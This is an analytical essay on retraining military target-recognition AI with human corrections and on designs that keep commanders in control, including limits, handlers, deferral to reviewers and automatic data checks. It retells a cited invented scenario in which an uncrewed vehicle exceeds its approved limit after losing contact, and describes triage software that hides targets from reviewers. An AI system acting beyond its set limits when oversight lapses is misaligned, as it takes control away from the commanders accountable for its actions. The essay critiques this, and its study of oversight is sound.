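Project Maven's deputy chief, Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, described the usual cycle of correction and retraining in C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018). If the software labelled a palm tree as a person, the analyst pressed a button marked "train AI", and the system saved the video frames from just before and after. Staff outside the war zone relabelled the frames, and developers retrained the model and sent the new version back to the field. Floyd said the team had expected this to take a long time, but that it took about a day or less.

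The analyst only clicks a button to flag an error, and other people supply the right label. Some of Maven's best labellers were airmen waiting for their security clearances. No strike depended on how fast they worked, but they probably knew less about the area than the analyst who flagged the error.

Developers also have to clean the stored corrections before using them. Two people may have labelled the same truck differently, or 200 nearly identical frames may show the same palm tree. Retraining then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs match the labels more closely. Developers then need to test the new version on images it hasn't trained on, because a model can score well on familiar images by memorising them. Floyd describes retraining followed by redeployment and doesn't mention a test in between, though Maven's developers may well have tested each version.

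### Maven's rise from 60% to 80%

The best-known evidence that corrections improve military AI comes from Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). A few days into a trial on video from a ScanEagle drone in the Middle East, Maven's software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. After just over a week, during which the team refined the algorithm six times, it was right about 80% of the time.

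If these figures are the share of the software's marks that were right, the improvement would also have saved time. To confirm 100 real objects, an analyst would have to check about 167 marks at 60% accuracy, but only 125 at 80%. At 30 seconds per check, the work would take 63 minutes instead of 83, a saving of about a quarter, with no less time spent on each check.

Part of the gain was probably a one-off, because the trial site looked different from the thousands of hours of archived drone video the developers had used to train the model. Shanahan, who was overseeing the project, mentioned scrub, fewer buildings and animals as possible differences. Corrections are especially valuable when a model is first used on new terrain, and another week of them would probably have added less.

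A gain of 20 points on unfamiliar ground is plausible, but it's also hard to tell how much the analysts' corrections contributed to it. Government Executive doesn't explain who decided which identifications were right, how many they checked, or whether both versions of the software analysed the same video. The later footage may have been clearer, and some of the updates may have fixed other faults.

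Floyd later said that staff in Africa Command had retrained the software six times in five days. He called this the first deployment, but the earlier article placed the first trial in the Middle East, so it is unclear whether the two accounts describe the same week. He gave no accuracy figures.

### Faster updates for the Navy and Ukraine

The US Navy's Project AMMO updates the models that help underwater drones recognise targets, at first mainly mines. With software from five companies, the project cut the time for an update from six months to a few days, according to Verdict. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* puts the reduction at 97%, which would leave five or six days, and reports that the Navy demonstrated it at an exercise in autumn 2023. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports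 that the project received another $16.5 million in 2025 and is expanding beyond mines.

None of these reports gives the models' accuracy before and after an update. Faster updates still matter, because an enemy can change what the model has to recognise. If the enemy introduces a new decoy every two weeks, a model that takes six months to update is always out of date, while one that takes five days is up to date for nine days out of every 14.

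Ukraine has a similar delay with Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. According to CSIS, the team needs about a week to record enough examples of a new type of drone for training, and then updates all the stations remotely. The team spends most of that week waiting for examples, so faster computers wouldn't shorten it much.

### Ukraine's five million frames

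Ukraine has also built a large collection of labelled battlefield images. According to CSIS, the volunteers who became the defence ministry's Avengers team began in 2022 with video from fixed cameras along main roads. When Russian forces retreated from the north, their vehicles stopped using most of those roads, and the models trained on that video became less useful. The team switched to drone footage, which showed vehicles from other angles and at other sizes.

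The ministry didn't have enough staff to label all the data, so volunteers and companies helped. The Avengers team wrote common rules for them and put together a set of test images that don't appear in the training data. The test images of one Russian tank, for example, show it in different colours, camouflaged, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. This is good practice because a model that has learned to recognise only tanks in plain view will fail the test, so the problem will show up before the model is used in battle.

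Ukraine's training collection now contains five million labelled frames, according to its Ministry of Defence (*Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*). In March 2026 the government opened its battlefield data to allies (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). Developers submit their code to a secure platform and train their models there, but can't copy the images (UNITED24 Media, *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*). Britain has since signed a deal for access (UK government, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*), and up to 12 British companies can take part (Mukhina, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, 2026).

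People who work with Ukrainian data disagree somewhat about whether more of it is better. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who uses the name Walrus, told Euromaidan Press for *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that good labels matter far more than the model, and that labelling and cleaning are among the most expensive parts of the work. The founder of a German company credits his system's performance partly to training it on millions of videos. Both may be right, since a larger dataset can average out labellers' random mistakes but can't remove a mistake that most of them share.

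Neither the ministry nor its partners appear to have published a model's accuracy before and after retraining on human corrections. It's also unclear how many of the five million labels correct a model's mistake and how many just describe what is in the footage.

Maven's airmen and Ukraine's volunteers labelled footage that others had recorded, and a force could employ people like them even if its weapons fired without approval. The claim that human corrections improve a system is therefore a strong argument for paying people to label data, but a weaker one for having an officer approve each strike. Her review still helps if she catches mistakes that labellers would miss or knows something that isn't in the footage.

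### The closest thing to a military before-and-after test

*A Workflow-Oriented Framework for Asynchronous Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a test closer to what is needed. A person reviewed the output of an image-recognition model on a computer called the Tactical Unit. The model had missed ships, so the person ordered retraining on a more powerful machine elsewhere and approved the new version once its scores were good enough.

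The published result is a pair of pictures, and in the second the retrained model marks several ships that the first version missed. The first version marked something that is called a "building" in the text but a "vehicle" in the caption. Improving the model wasn't the main aim, and the experiment does show that a person can order and approve retraining without stopping other work. But no accuracy figures are given, so it doesn't show how much accuracy rose or whether the new model got worse at anything else.

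The algorithm change in the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment doesn't fill the gap either, because officials only estimated its effect.

### Choosing which images people label

Labelling is expensive, so it helps to have people label the images that will improve the model most, an approach researchers call active learning. *Portable Active Learning for Object Detection* (2026) describes it as a loop in which developers train a model on the labelled images, software selects a fixed number of unlabelled ones, and a person labels them. Developers then add these images to the labelled set and repeat the loop.

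Most of this research is civilian. Zhang, Zumbrun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Assisted Active Learning for Object Detection Annotation*, used public collections of aerial and satellite images, not combat footage, although three of the four also worked with the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Their software looks for objects about which the current model is unsure. It compares the box that the model draws around an object with a box from a separate, general-purpose program, and combines how well the boxes match with the model's confidence in its label:

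uncertainty = 1 − 2 × confidence × match / (confidence + match).

If the model is 90% confident that an object is a ship and the boxes match at 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.1. If the boxes match at only 0.3, the uncertainty rises to 0.55, and the software is more likely to send the image to a person. The software also avoids picking many similar images, because the model learns little from a tenth picture of the same harbour.

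Zhang and colleagues found that this method worked as well as or better than others at most labelling budgets. The advantage was greatest when few images had labels, as is the case for an army that has just arrived somewhere new. Choosing the right images to label may therefore shorten the first and most valuable part of the cycle, but the experiment did not test labelling during a battle.

Researchers in this field often call the person who labels the images an "oracle", which implies that the labels are correct, a large assumption in military use.

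### When reviewers confirm mistakes

Suppose a model labels 100 images and gets 20 wrong, and reviewers catch half of its errors without spoiling any right answers.

| Images | Model's label | What the reviewer does | Label that goes into the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Right | Confirms it | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Corrects it | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Confirms it | Wrong |

Ten of the 100 "human-verified" labels are wrong, down from 20, so retraining on them will probably help. But because a person has approved the remaining errors, developers have less reason to check them again.

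Using the same labels to test a model does more damage. The original model agrees with 90 of them, the 80 it got right and the ten mistakes that reviewers accepted, so it scores 90% although its real accuracy is 80%. A perfect model would also score 90%, because it would disagree with the ten wrong labels. An army relying on this test might therefore reject a model that had fixed every error. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a civilian study of text labelling, raises a similar concern about measuring a model's performance with labels that the model has influenced.

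People tend to confirm more wrong labels when correcting them takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 Americans check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. Paying participants for accuracy had no consistent effect. Those sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it.

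These were civilians working on spreadsheets, but the result supports the design of Maven's button, which let an analyst report a mistake with one click and left the relabelling to others. Having to fill in a form for each rejected target gives an officer a reason to approve targets instead.

The model's suggestion can also influence people who have plenty of time. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared labels from people who saw a proposed category with a small set from people who saw none. People could lean towards confirming the proposal, though the effect varied with how ambiguous the object was and how distinct its category was. This research used civilian images too. Armed forces could run a similar, inexpensive check by having some labellers work without seeing the model's answer and then comparing the results.

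A second reviewer catches fewer errors when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the first reviewer misses ten errors. If the second independently catches half of them, five remain, but if the same blurred outline misleads both, all ten remain with two approvals. *JABER* (2026) warns that when people and AI labellers share a bias, quality-control software can wrongly count their agreement as independent evidence.

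Removing wrong labels can make a retrained model much more accurate. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested software that flags suspicious labels, using everyday photographs. When 20% of the labels in one collection were wrong, the model was 90.6% accurate. Retraining without the flagged images raised accuracy to 98.1%, while removing the same number of images at random raised it only to 90.7%.

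In that test, though, the wrong labels were random. Accuracy rose only from 80.3% to 82.2% on food photographs whose labels came from the web. Mistakes that a military reviewer misses are more likely to follow a pattern, because both the model and the reviewer got them wrong. Software that uses a trained model to find bad labels may have trouble finding them.

### Missed targets and unknown outcomes

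A reviewer who sees only what the model marks can correct its false alarms but not the targets it misses. The Ukrainian ministry says its AI detects 70% of all enemy targets in the drone video it analyses, but doesn't explain how it calculated the figure. If the figure is right, such a reviewer would never see 300 of every 1,000 targets. Retraining on the other 700 may make the model better at recognising tanks it already finds without helping it find those under nets.

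The active-learning method has a similar problem. Its uncertainty score covers only objects that both the model and the general-purpose program have found. An object the model misses completely adds nothing to the score, though it can still affect the later step, when the software picks a varied set from its shortlist.

People can find some of the targets a model misses by watching footage in which it marked nothing. If 1% of such clips contain a target, someone who checks 1,000 random clips will find about ten. This is slow, but it also gives an unbiased estimate of how much the model misses. Maven's operators could also use a slider to set how confident the software had to be before it marked an object. Floyd said that lowering it from 80% to 20% might reveal things a person wouldn't normally see. The lower setting would also produce more false alarms, and targets to which the model gave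 almost no confidence would still go unmarked.

Even when a reviewer sees a target, nobody may ever learn whether she judged it correctly. Suppose software labels a truck as carrying rockets. If she approves a strike, a large second explosion would support the label. If the truck only burns, the drone video may not show what it was carrying, and the strike has destroyed the best evidence. If she refuses and the truck drives off, nobody finds out what was in it.

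If developers treat every approval as a correct answer, the model will learn to predict what officers approve, which is useful only if the officers checked carefully. An approval based on a 20-second check, like those of Lavender's targets, would confirm little more than that the target was a man.

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College study, points out that people can check a model's identification of a tank against the sensor data, but can't know in advance whether a plan will work. Even the outcome doesn't show whether the plan was good, since a plan that fails may still have been the best one available, and one that succeeds may have rested on a false pattern. Corrections should therefore be a much more reliable way to improve software that recognises vehicles than software that recommends courses of action or judges what an enemy intends.

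### Retrained models can get worse

Training on new examples can also overwrite what a model learned from old ones. If developers correct a model's mistakes in the desert and retrain it mostly on desert footage, it may improve there but lose accuracy in forests, where nobody is currently checking it. Maven's team expected to need different algorithms for different regions and wanted operators to choose between them. The Avengers team found that small models for particular kinds of footage were more accurate than one large model. Using separate models limits the damage from each retraining, but someone then has to notice when a unit is using the wrong one.

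Accuracy can change considerably even within a single round of training. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) trained a model to identify military vehicles in radar images and tested it at several points during training. Its accuracy rose from 92.6% after 500 training steps to 98.2% after 600, then fell to 95.0% after 700. The researchers warn that the version with the best score often does less well on new data.

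A careful test takes time and a fair number of images. If a model is 95% accurate, its score on 200 test images will often be off by a point or two by chance, so a small improvement could easily be luck. Six retrainings in five days leave 20 hours per cycle for labelling, training and any testing. That may be enough for software that helps analysts search video, but it seems short for software whose mistakes could lead to a strike.

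### Conditions for improvement

Corrections can improve a model only if someone can detect its errors. An analyst can see from the video that the software has mistaken a palm tree for a person, but she can't tell from a score that it has mistaken a man for a militant. A record of her decisions on such scores would mostly show how often she agreed with the software.

Someone also needs information that didn't come from the model, such as a patrol report, an image from a second sensor, or a label from a person who hasn't seen the model's answer.

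The correction then needs to reach the training data reliably, along with the reason for it. An officer may refuse to strike a real missile launcher because it is parked beside a hospital. If the system stores her refusal as "not a launcher", retraining will make the model worse at finding launchers. A form with separate questions about whether the label is right and whether to strike would prevent this and take seconds to fill in.

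Before release, developers should test the new version against the old one on footage that neither has trained on, labeled by people who have not seen either version's output. The footage should include both places where the old version worked well and places where it failed. If the new version finds more launchers in the desert but fewer in the forest, commanders can use it in the desert and keep the old one for the forest while developers try again.

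## Designs meant to keep both speed and control

Retraining improves only later versions of a system. Designers have proposed four ways to keep an officer in charge of the current version without making every action wait for her. She can set limits before the mission starts, and cases can be sorted so that fewer need her judgment. Designers hope that automatic data checks and better-designed screens will also make her judgments more accurate.

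### Limits on area, time and target

A commander can confine a weapon to one area, one period and one type of target, and then let it strike after launch without further approval. This design saves the most time, but the commander cannot review each target, so the limits have to prevent the mistakes that a review might have caught.

How well they do so depends on how tight they are:

expected mistakes = civilian vehicles per km² per hour × area × hours × chance of mistaking one for a target.

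Suppose two civilian vehicles an hour drive into each square kilometre, and the weapon mistakes 1% of them for missile launchers. If it searches 4 km² for half an hour, it will encounter four vehicles and make an average of 0.04 mistakes, or one every 25 missions. If it searches 100 km² for six hours, it will encounter 1,200 vehicles and make an average of 12 mistakes.

Tight limits take time to set, though, because someone first has to find out which four square kilometres the launcher is in. A machine can keep to a time limit very reliably, and to an area limit until someone jams its satellite navigation, but a limit on target type is only as reliable as the software that recognises the target. Patriot's automatic mode limited targets by type in 2003, and its description of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to fit a British Tornado coming in to land.

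### "Meaningful human command"

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that commanders should give machines a purpose as well as limits. They base this on mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. They contrast this approach with "meaningful human control", which they define as direct oversight by a person who can intervene, and argue that such oversight wastes the machine's speed and often needs a radio link that an enemy can attack. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed writing instructions in advance for a range of situations, much as patients write directives about their medical care.

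Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented story. An uncrewed vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery, and it offers the commander three routes with different speeds and risks of detection. The commander picks the middle one. The vehicle must report back if its risk of detection rises above normal, or if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. It slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%, and simply informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle's report doesn't get through, so it takes the detour, which the commander approves partway through.

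The commander spends some time comparing routes before the vehicle leaves, and then has only one real decision to make during the journey. Hepworth and colleagues count the unapproved detour as a success because it served the commander's purpose. It probably was a success in this story, since waiting beside the tree could have killed the soldier. But the 5% limit no longer applied once the radio failed, and an enemy with a jammer can choose when that happens. If the limit had been on how many civilians a strike may endanger, the same rule would have let a weapon exceed it whenever the enemy jammed the link.

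Each limit could come with its own instruction for what the machine does if it loses its link to the operator. A rescue vehicle could carry on, while an armed drone would have to hold its fire. Holding fire protects civilians better, but it also lets an enemy stop the attack by jamming the link, so the army would lose some of the advantage that Hepworth and colleagues want from delegation.

The story is also a weak test. In 2020 Robert Bunker judged that four principles of mission command, including commander's intent and disciplined initiative, applied only partly to machines. Hepworth and colleagues change all four verdicts to "yes", relying partly on the story, but a fictional vehicle that understands its orders doesn't show that a real one would. They acknowledge that researchers have measured how well people understand machines, but that nobody has defined what it would mean for a machine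 to share that understanding.

### Humans as handlers

A commander who sets limits for a machine has to know how it will behave within them. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood doubts that technical explanations are enough for this. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), he compares opaque AI systems to combat dogs. A dog's handler can't explain what goes on in its brain, but she has worked with it long enough to sense when it is likely to misbehave.

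Wood wants future handlers to join while developers are still training the system. They would learn what data it trains on, try to trick or break it, deploy with it, and help technicians when something goes wrong. In the field, the handler would decide whether to "take off the leash" and would be responsible for the result. The handler's gut feeling would serve as a quick check when there is no time to read explanations. Handlers would therefore exercise much of their judgment during training and when deciding whether to release the machine, which saves time in battle but takes a good deal of time beforehand.

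A gut feeling can be wrong, as it was for the pilot in the DARPA test who switched off his AI assistant. Wood concedes that pet owners aren't always good at predicting their animals, and he thinks handlers also need some technical knowledge. He also separates trust that a system will hit its target from trust that it will hold back when civilians are nearby. A handler who has only seen it fire on a range may have good reason for the first kind of trust but very little for the second.

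Machines also differ from dogs in ways that make them harder to know. One faulty program can repeat the same mistake across many networked weapons, and an enemy can corrupt its training data. Developers can also replace the program overnight. Maven's team refined its algorithm six times in just over a week, so a handler's sense of how one version behaved might have misled her a few days later. Wood proposes involving handlers in the retraining, but armies would then have to keep people in the same job for years, which the US Army failed to do with its Patriot crews. Handlers may also grow too attached to their machines. Wood mentions a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

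Wood describes his proposal as a sketch and reports no trial. A trial would be fairly easy to run. Organisers could show new images to handlers and to ordinary trained operators, and give each person five seconds to predict which ones the software will get wrong. If the handlers did no better, their familiarity with the system would be of little use as a quick check.

### Sending people only some of the cases

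In a sorting design, software handles routine cases and sends uncertain or serious ones to a person. The simplest version sends every case in which the model's confidence falls below a set level. This can waste the person's time, because cases that are hard for the model may be just as hard for the person.

Computer scientists have developed a method called learning to defer, which takes her ability into account. Developers collect past cases with known answers, along with what the model and the reviewers said about each. They then train the software to recognise the cases in which a reviewer is more likely to be right, with a penalty for each error and a smaller one for each use of a reviewer's time. In effect, the software should send a case to a person if

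(chance the reviewer is right − chance the model is right) × cost of an error > cost of a review.

Suppose the penalty is 100 points for an error and ten for a review. If the software is 70% likely to be right about a truck and a human reviewer is 85% likely, review cuts the expected penalty for errors by 15 points, so the software sends her the case. If the chances are 55% and 60%, review cuts it by only five points, so the software keeps the case even though its answer is less likely to be right than in the first case. But if the chances are still 55% and 60% and the truck is parked outside a hospital, where the penalty for an error is 1,000 points, review cuts the expected penalty by 50 points and the software sends her the case. When neither is likely to be right, the best choice may be not to strike, so the software needs that option too.

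The experiment with hotel reviews and birds, from the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, suggests how much dividing the work could help. People using the AI were less accurate than the AI alone on the hotel reviews, but more accurate on the birds. With equal numbers of each, people using the AI for every decision would average 79.5% accuracy. If the AI handled the hotel reviews alone and people using the AI handled the birds, the average would rise to 81.5% with half as many human decisions. Nobody tested that combination, and deciding which cases need a person would be much harder when the difficult case is one truck among a thousand.

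The table uses invented figures to show what sorting might do with 1,000 proposed targets, 50 of them wrong. It assumes that good sorting sends a reviewer 100 cases, including 30 of the 50 errors, and that she catches 60% of the errors she sees if she spends two minutes on each case, or 90% if she spends ten. It leaves out the real targets she wrongly rejects.

| What the reviewer checks | Review time | Errors caught | Errors left |
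|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases, 2 minutes each | 33 hours 20 minutes | 30 | 20 |
| 100 random cases, 2 minutes each | 3 hours 20 minutes | 3 | 47 |
| 100 sorted cases, 2 minutes each | 3 hours 20 minutes | 18 | 32 |
| 100 sorted cases, 10 minutes each | 16 hours 40 minutes | 27 | 23 |

Sorting can save half the reviewer's time and still catch almost as many errors if she spends some of the saved time on the harder cases. But she will miss the 20 errors among the 900 cases she never sees, however carefully she reviews the other 100.

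Sending just the uncertain or grave decisions to a person works only if the software can detect when it might be wrong. The Air Force program that looked for missiles from a new angle reported high confidence even though it was usually wrong, so sorting by confidence would have sent few of its mistakes to a person. Sorting by the gravity of the decision can fail for a similar reason, since a school that the database lists as a barracks will look like a target with few civilians in it.

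An enemy can also exploit the sorting by learning what the software treats as routine and using that to hide. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) describes a training exercise in which he was on the team playing the enemy. His team's AI system was watching a hotel's cameras when someone from the opposing team left through a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The software ranked that camera's video below more confident matches elsewhere, so it dropped out of view. An analyst rewound the video and noticed an uneven walk only after another sensor suggested that the person had left. Talbert presents this as an illustration, not as proof.

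One remedy is to check a random sample of the other 900 cases. A sample of 50 would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all 20 errors, while a sample of 200 would almost certainly include at least one. Checking 200 cases at two minutes each would take nearly seven hours. People could do this after the strikes without delaying any of them, but they would then find the errors too late to prevent them, and the audit could help only with the next thousand cases.

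### Software that checks for old or conflicting data

Software can check the information behind a recommendation before the recommendation reaches a person. It can check whether the latest image is older than a set limit, look up the coordinates on a public map, and compare how two databases describe the building. It can also flag any claim that came from a chatbot, such as the one about the Chinese ship's cargo. These checks take very little time, and people have to review only the flagged cases.

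In the earlier example, ten people needed just over four days to give each of 1,000 targets a half-hour review. If the software flags only the 200 targets whose latest image is more than two years old, the same ten people can review them in ten hours. The commander gives up a human check of the other 800, so mistakes in reading their newer images will go uncaught.

After the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir reportedly added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. Neither the company nor the Pentagon appears to have published how these functions work, how many bad records they find or how much time they add. The fault they address is also in dispute. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has called Bloomberg's account of the strike inaccurate, according to Banner & Backbone's *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate, Ongoing Wars, Palantir in the Spotlight*.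 Palantir also has political reasons to stress safety, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links its focus on civilian protection to the challenge it expects in a divided Washington.

The main objection to automatic checkers is that they may share the errors of the systems they check. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the errors that testers plant. At that rate, it would miss ten of 50 real errors. But if half of those 50 come from a database that both systems rely on, the checker would miss all 25 of them and catch 20 of the others, leaving 30 errors and a real success rate of 40%. The civilian software that finds wrong labels may have had a similar problem, since it helped much less with real labelling mistakes than with random ones.

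A rule that flags any image over two years old might solve this problem, while a different model using the same old photograph would not. The rule depends only on the image's age, so a wrong database entry about what the building is doesn't affect it. The rule is crude and will flag many correct records, but it fails for different reasons than a model trained to recognise buildings. It would not help in a case like the 2021 Kabul strike, where people misread live drone video.

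Someone also has to act on the warning, and some commanders in the Iran war reportedly didn't. A stronger design would keep a flagged target off the strike list until a named person had looked at new evidence. That would delay only the flagged targets. But a commander in a hurry may want the power to override the hold, and if she gets it, she may use it on all 200.

Targets without a flag create the opposite problem, because people may take the absence of a warning as approval. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House warning that people may come to rely too much on such systems and stop double-checking them. Talbert considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. A screen that listed which checks the software had run, and on what data, would at least make it harder to assume it had checked more than it had.

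### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

An interface can also make the reviewer record her own view of an image before it shows her the software's recommendation. She can still change her mind. This makes her think before she agrees and leaves her in full control, but each case takes longer than if she just read the recommendation and clicked.

In the best-known test, a civilian study called *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), people made decisions about food with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. All three designs aimed to make people think for themselves. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. The designs that reduced this error most were also the ones people liked least, and people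 who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

An army could order its officers to use a screen they dislike, but their dislike may lead them to work around it. An officer who wants to save time can enter any answer, wait for the machine's, and switch to it, and the record would look like careful independent review.

The military experiments don't show how much the design helps. All the West Point cadets had to answer before they saw the AI's advice, so that experiment had no comparison group. In the British virtual-reality experiment, people corrected more of the AI's errors when its advice came late, but the late advice was also more reliable.

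Talbert proposes a lighter version, in which the analyst sees the AI's recommendation straight away but its confidence score only after recording a judgment. This should stop a score of 95% from swaying the analyst, who would still know what the AI recommended. He also wants a one-sentence reason for every strike, and for each target to be approved by someone other than the person who found it. The screen should make questioning a target as easy as approving it, because he expects people to agree if objecting takes five clicks and agreeing takes one.

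Talbert says that hiding the score selectively wouldn't meaningfully slow operations, but he gives no measurements. Small delays can matter a lot when a reviewer is already busy. In the earlier queueing example, one reviewer took an average of a minute per case, 0.9 cases arrived a minute, and the mean time from arrival to decision was ten minutes. If the new screen adds six seconds to each review, that mean rises to 110 minutes. A second reviewer sharing the queue would cut it to about a minute and a half. An army that adds such a step without adding reviewers might therefore conclude that the step is unworkable, when the real problem is too few reviewers.

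Using the slower screen only where errors are common also helps. Suppose it adds a minute to each review and raises the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%. Reviewing all 1,000 targets this way, with 50 errors among them, would take 1,000 extra minutes and catch ten more errors, or 100 minutes per additional error caught. If reviewers used it only on the 100 sorted cases, which contain 30 errors, they would catch six more in 100 extra minutes, or about 17 minutes per additional error.

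### Rival options and the triage trap

Deciding first doesn't help when the software leaves a target or an explanation off the screen. Talbert calls this the triage trap. It differs from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the software has already removed the others, so she can only approve or refuse the one that is left, and being more sceptical wouldn't help her notice that anything is missing.

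Talbert's remedy is to make the software show rival options, and Pfaff gives an example of this. Software detects that a group of armoured vehicles has spread out too widely for defence but too irregularly for an attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation may be a feint, or may be protecting something valuable such as air defences. They then have the software search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit one explanation better than the other. People and software narrow down the possibilities together, so nobody has to accept the first answer. Pfaff thinks this matters most for judgments about what an enemy intends, where past accuracy is a poor guide.

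The example is hypothetical, and weighing several options takes longer than approving a single answer. A commander who needs two minutes to weigh one option would need six to weigh three with equal care. Talbert accepts this delay for planned strikes with serious consequences, but would relax his safeguards when defending against missiles and swarms, because a crew may have only seconds to respond.

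Three options may also share the same error. If the database lists a school as a barracks, all three may involve bombing the school. At least one option should therefore come from a person, or from a data source the software didn't use, and one should be to wait. The staff would have to say what they could learn by waiting and how long the target is likely to stay.
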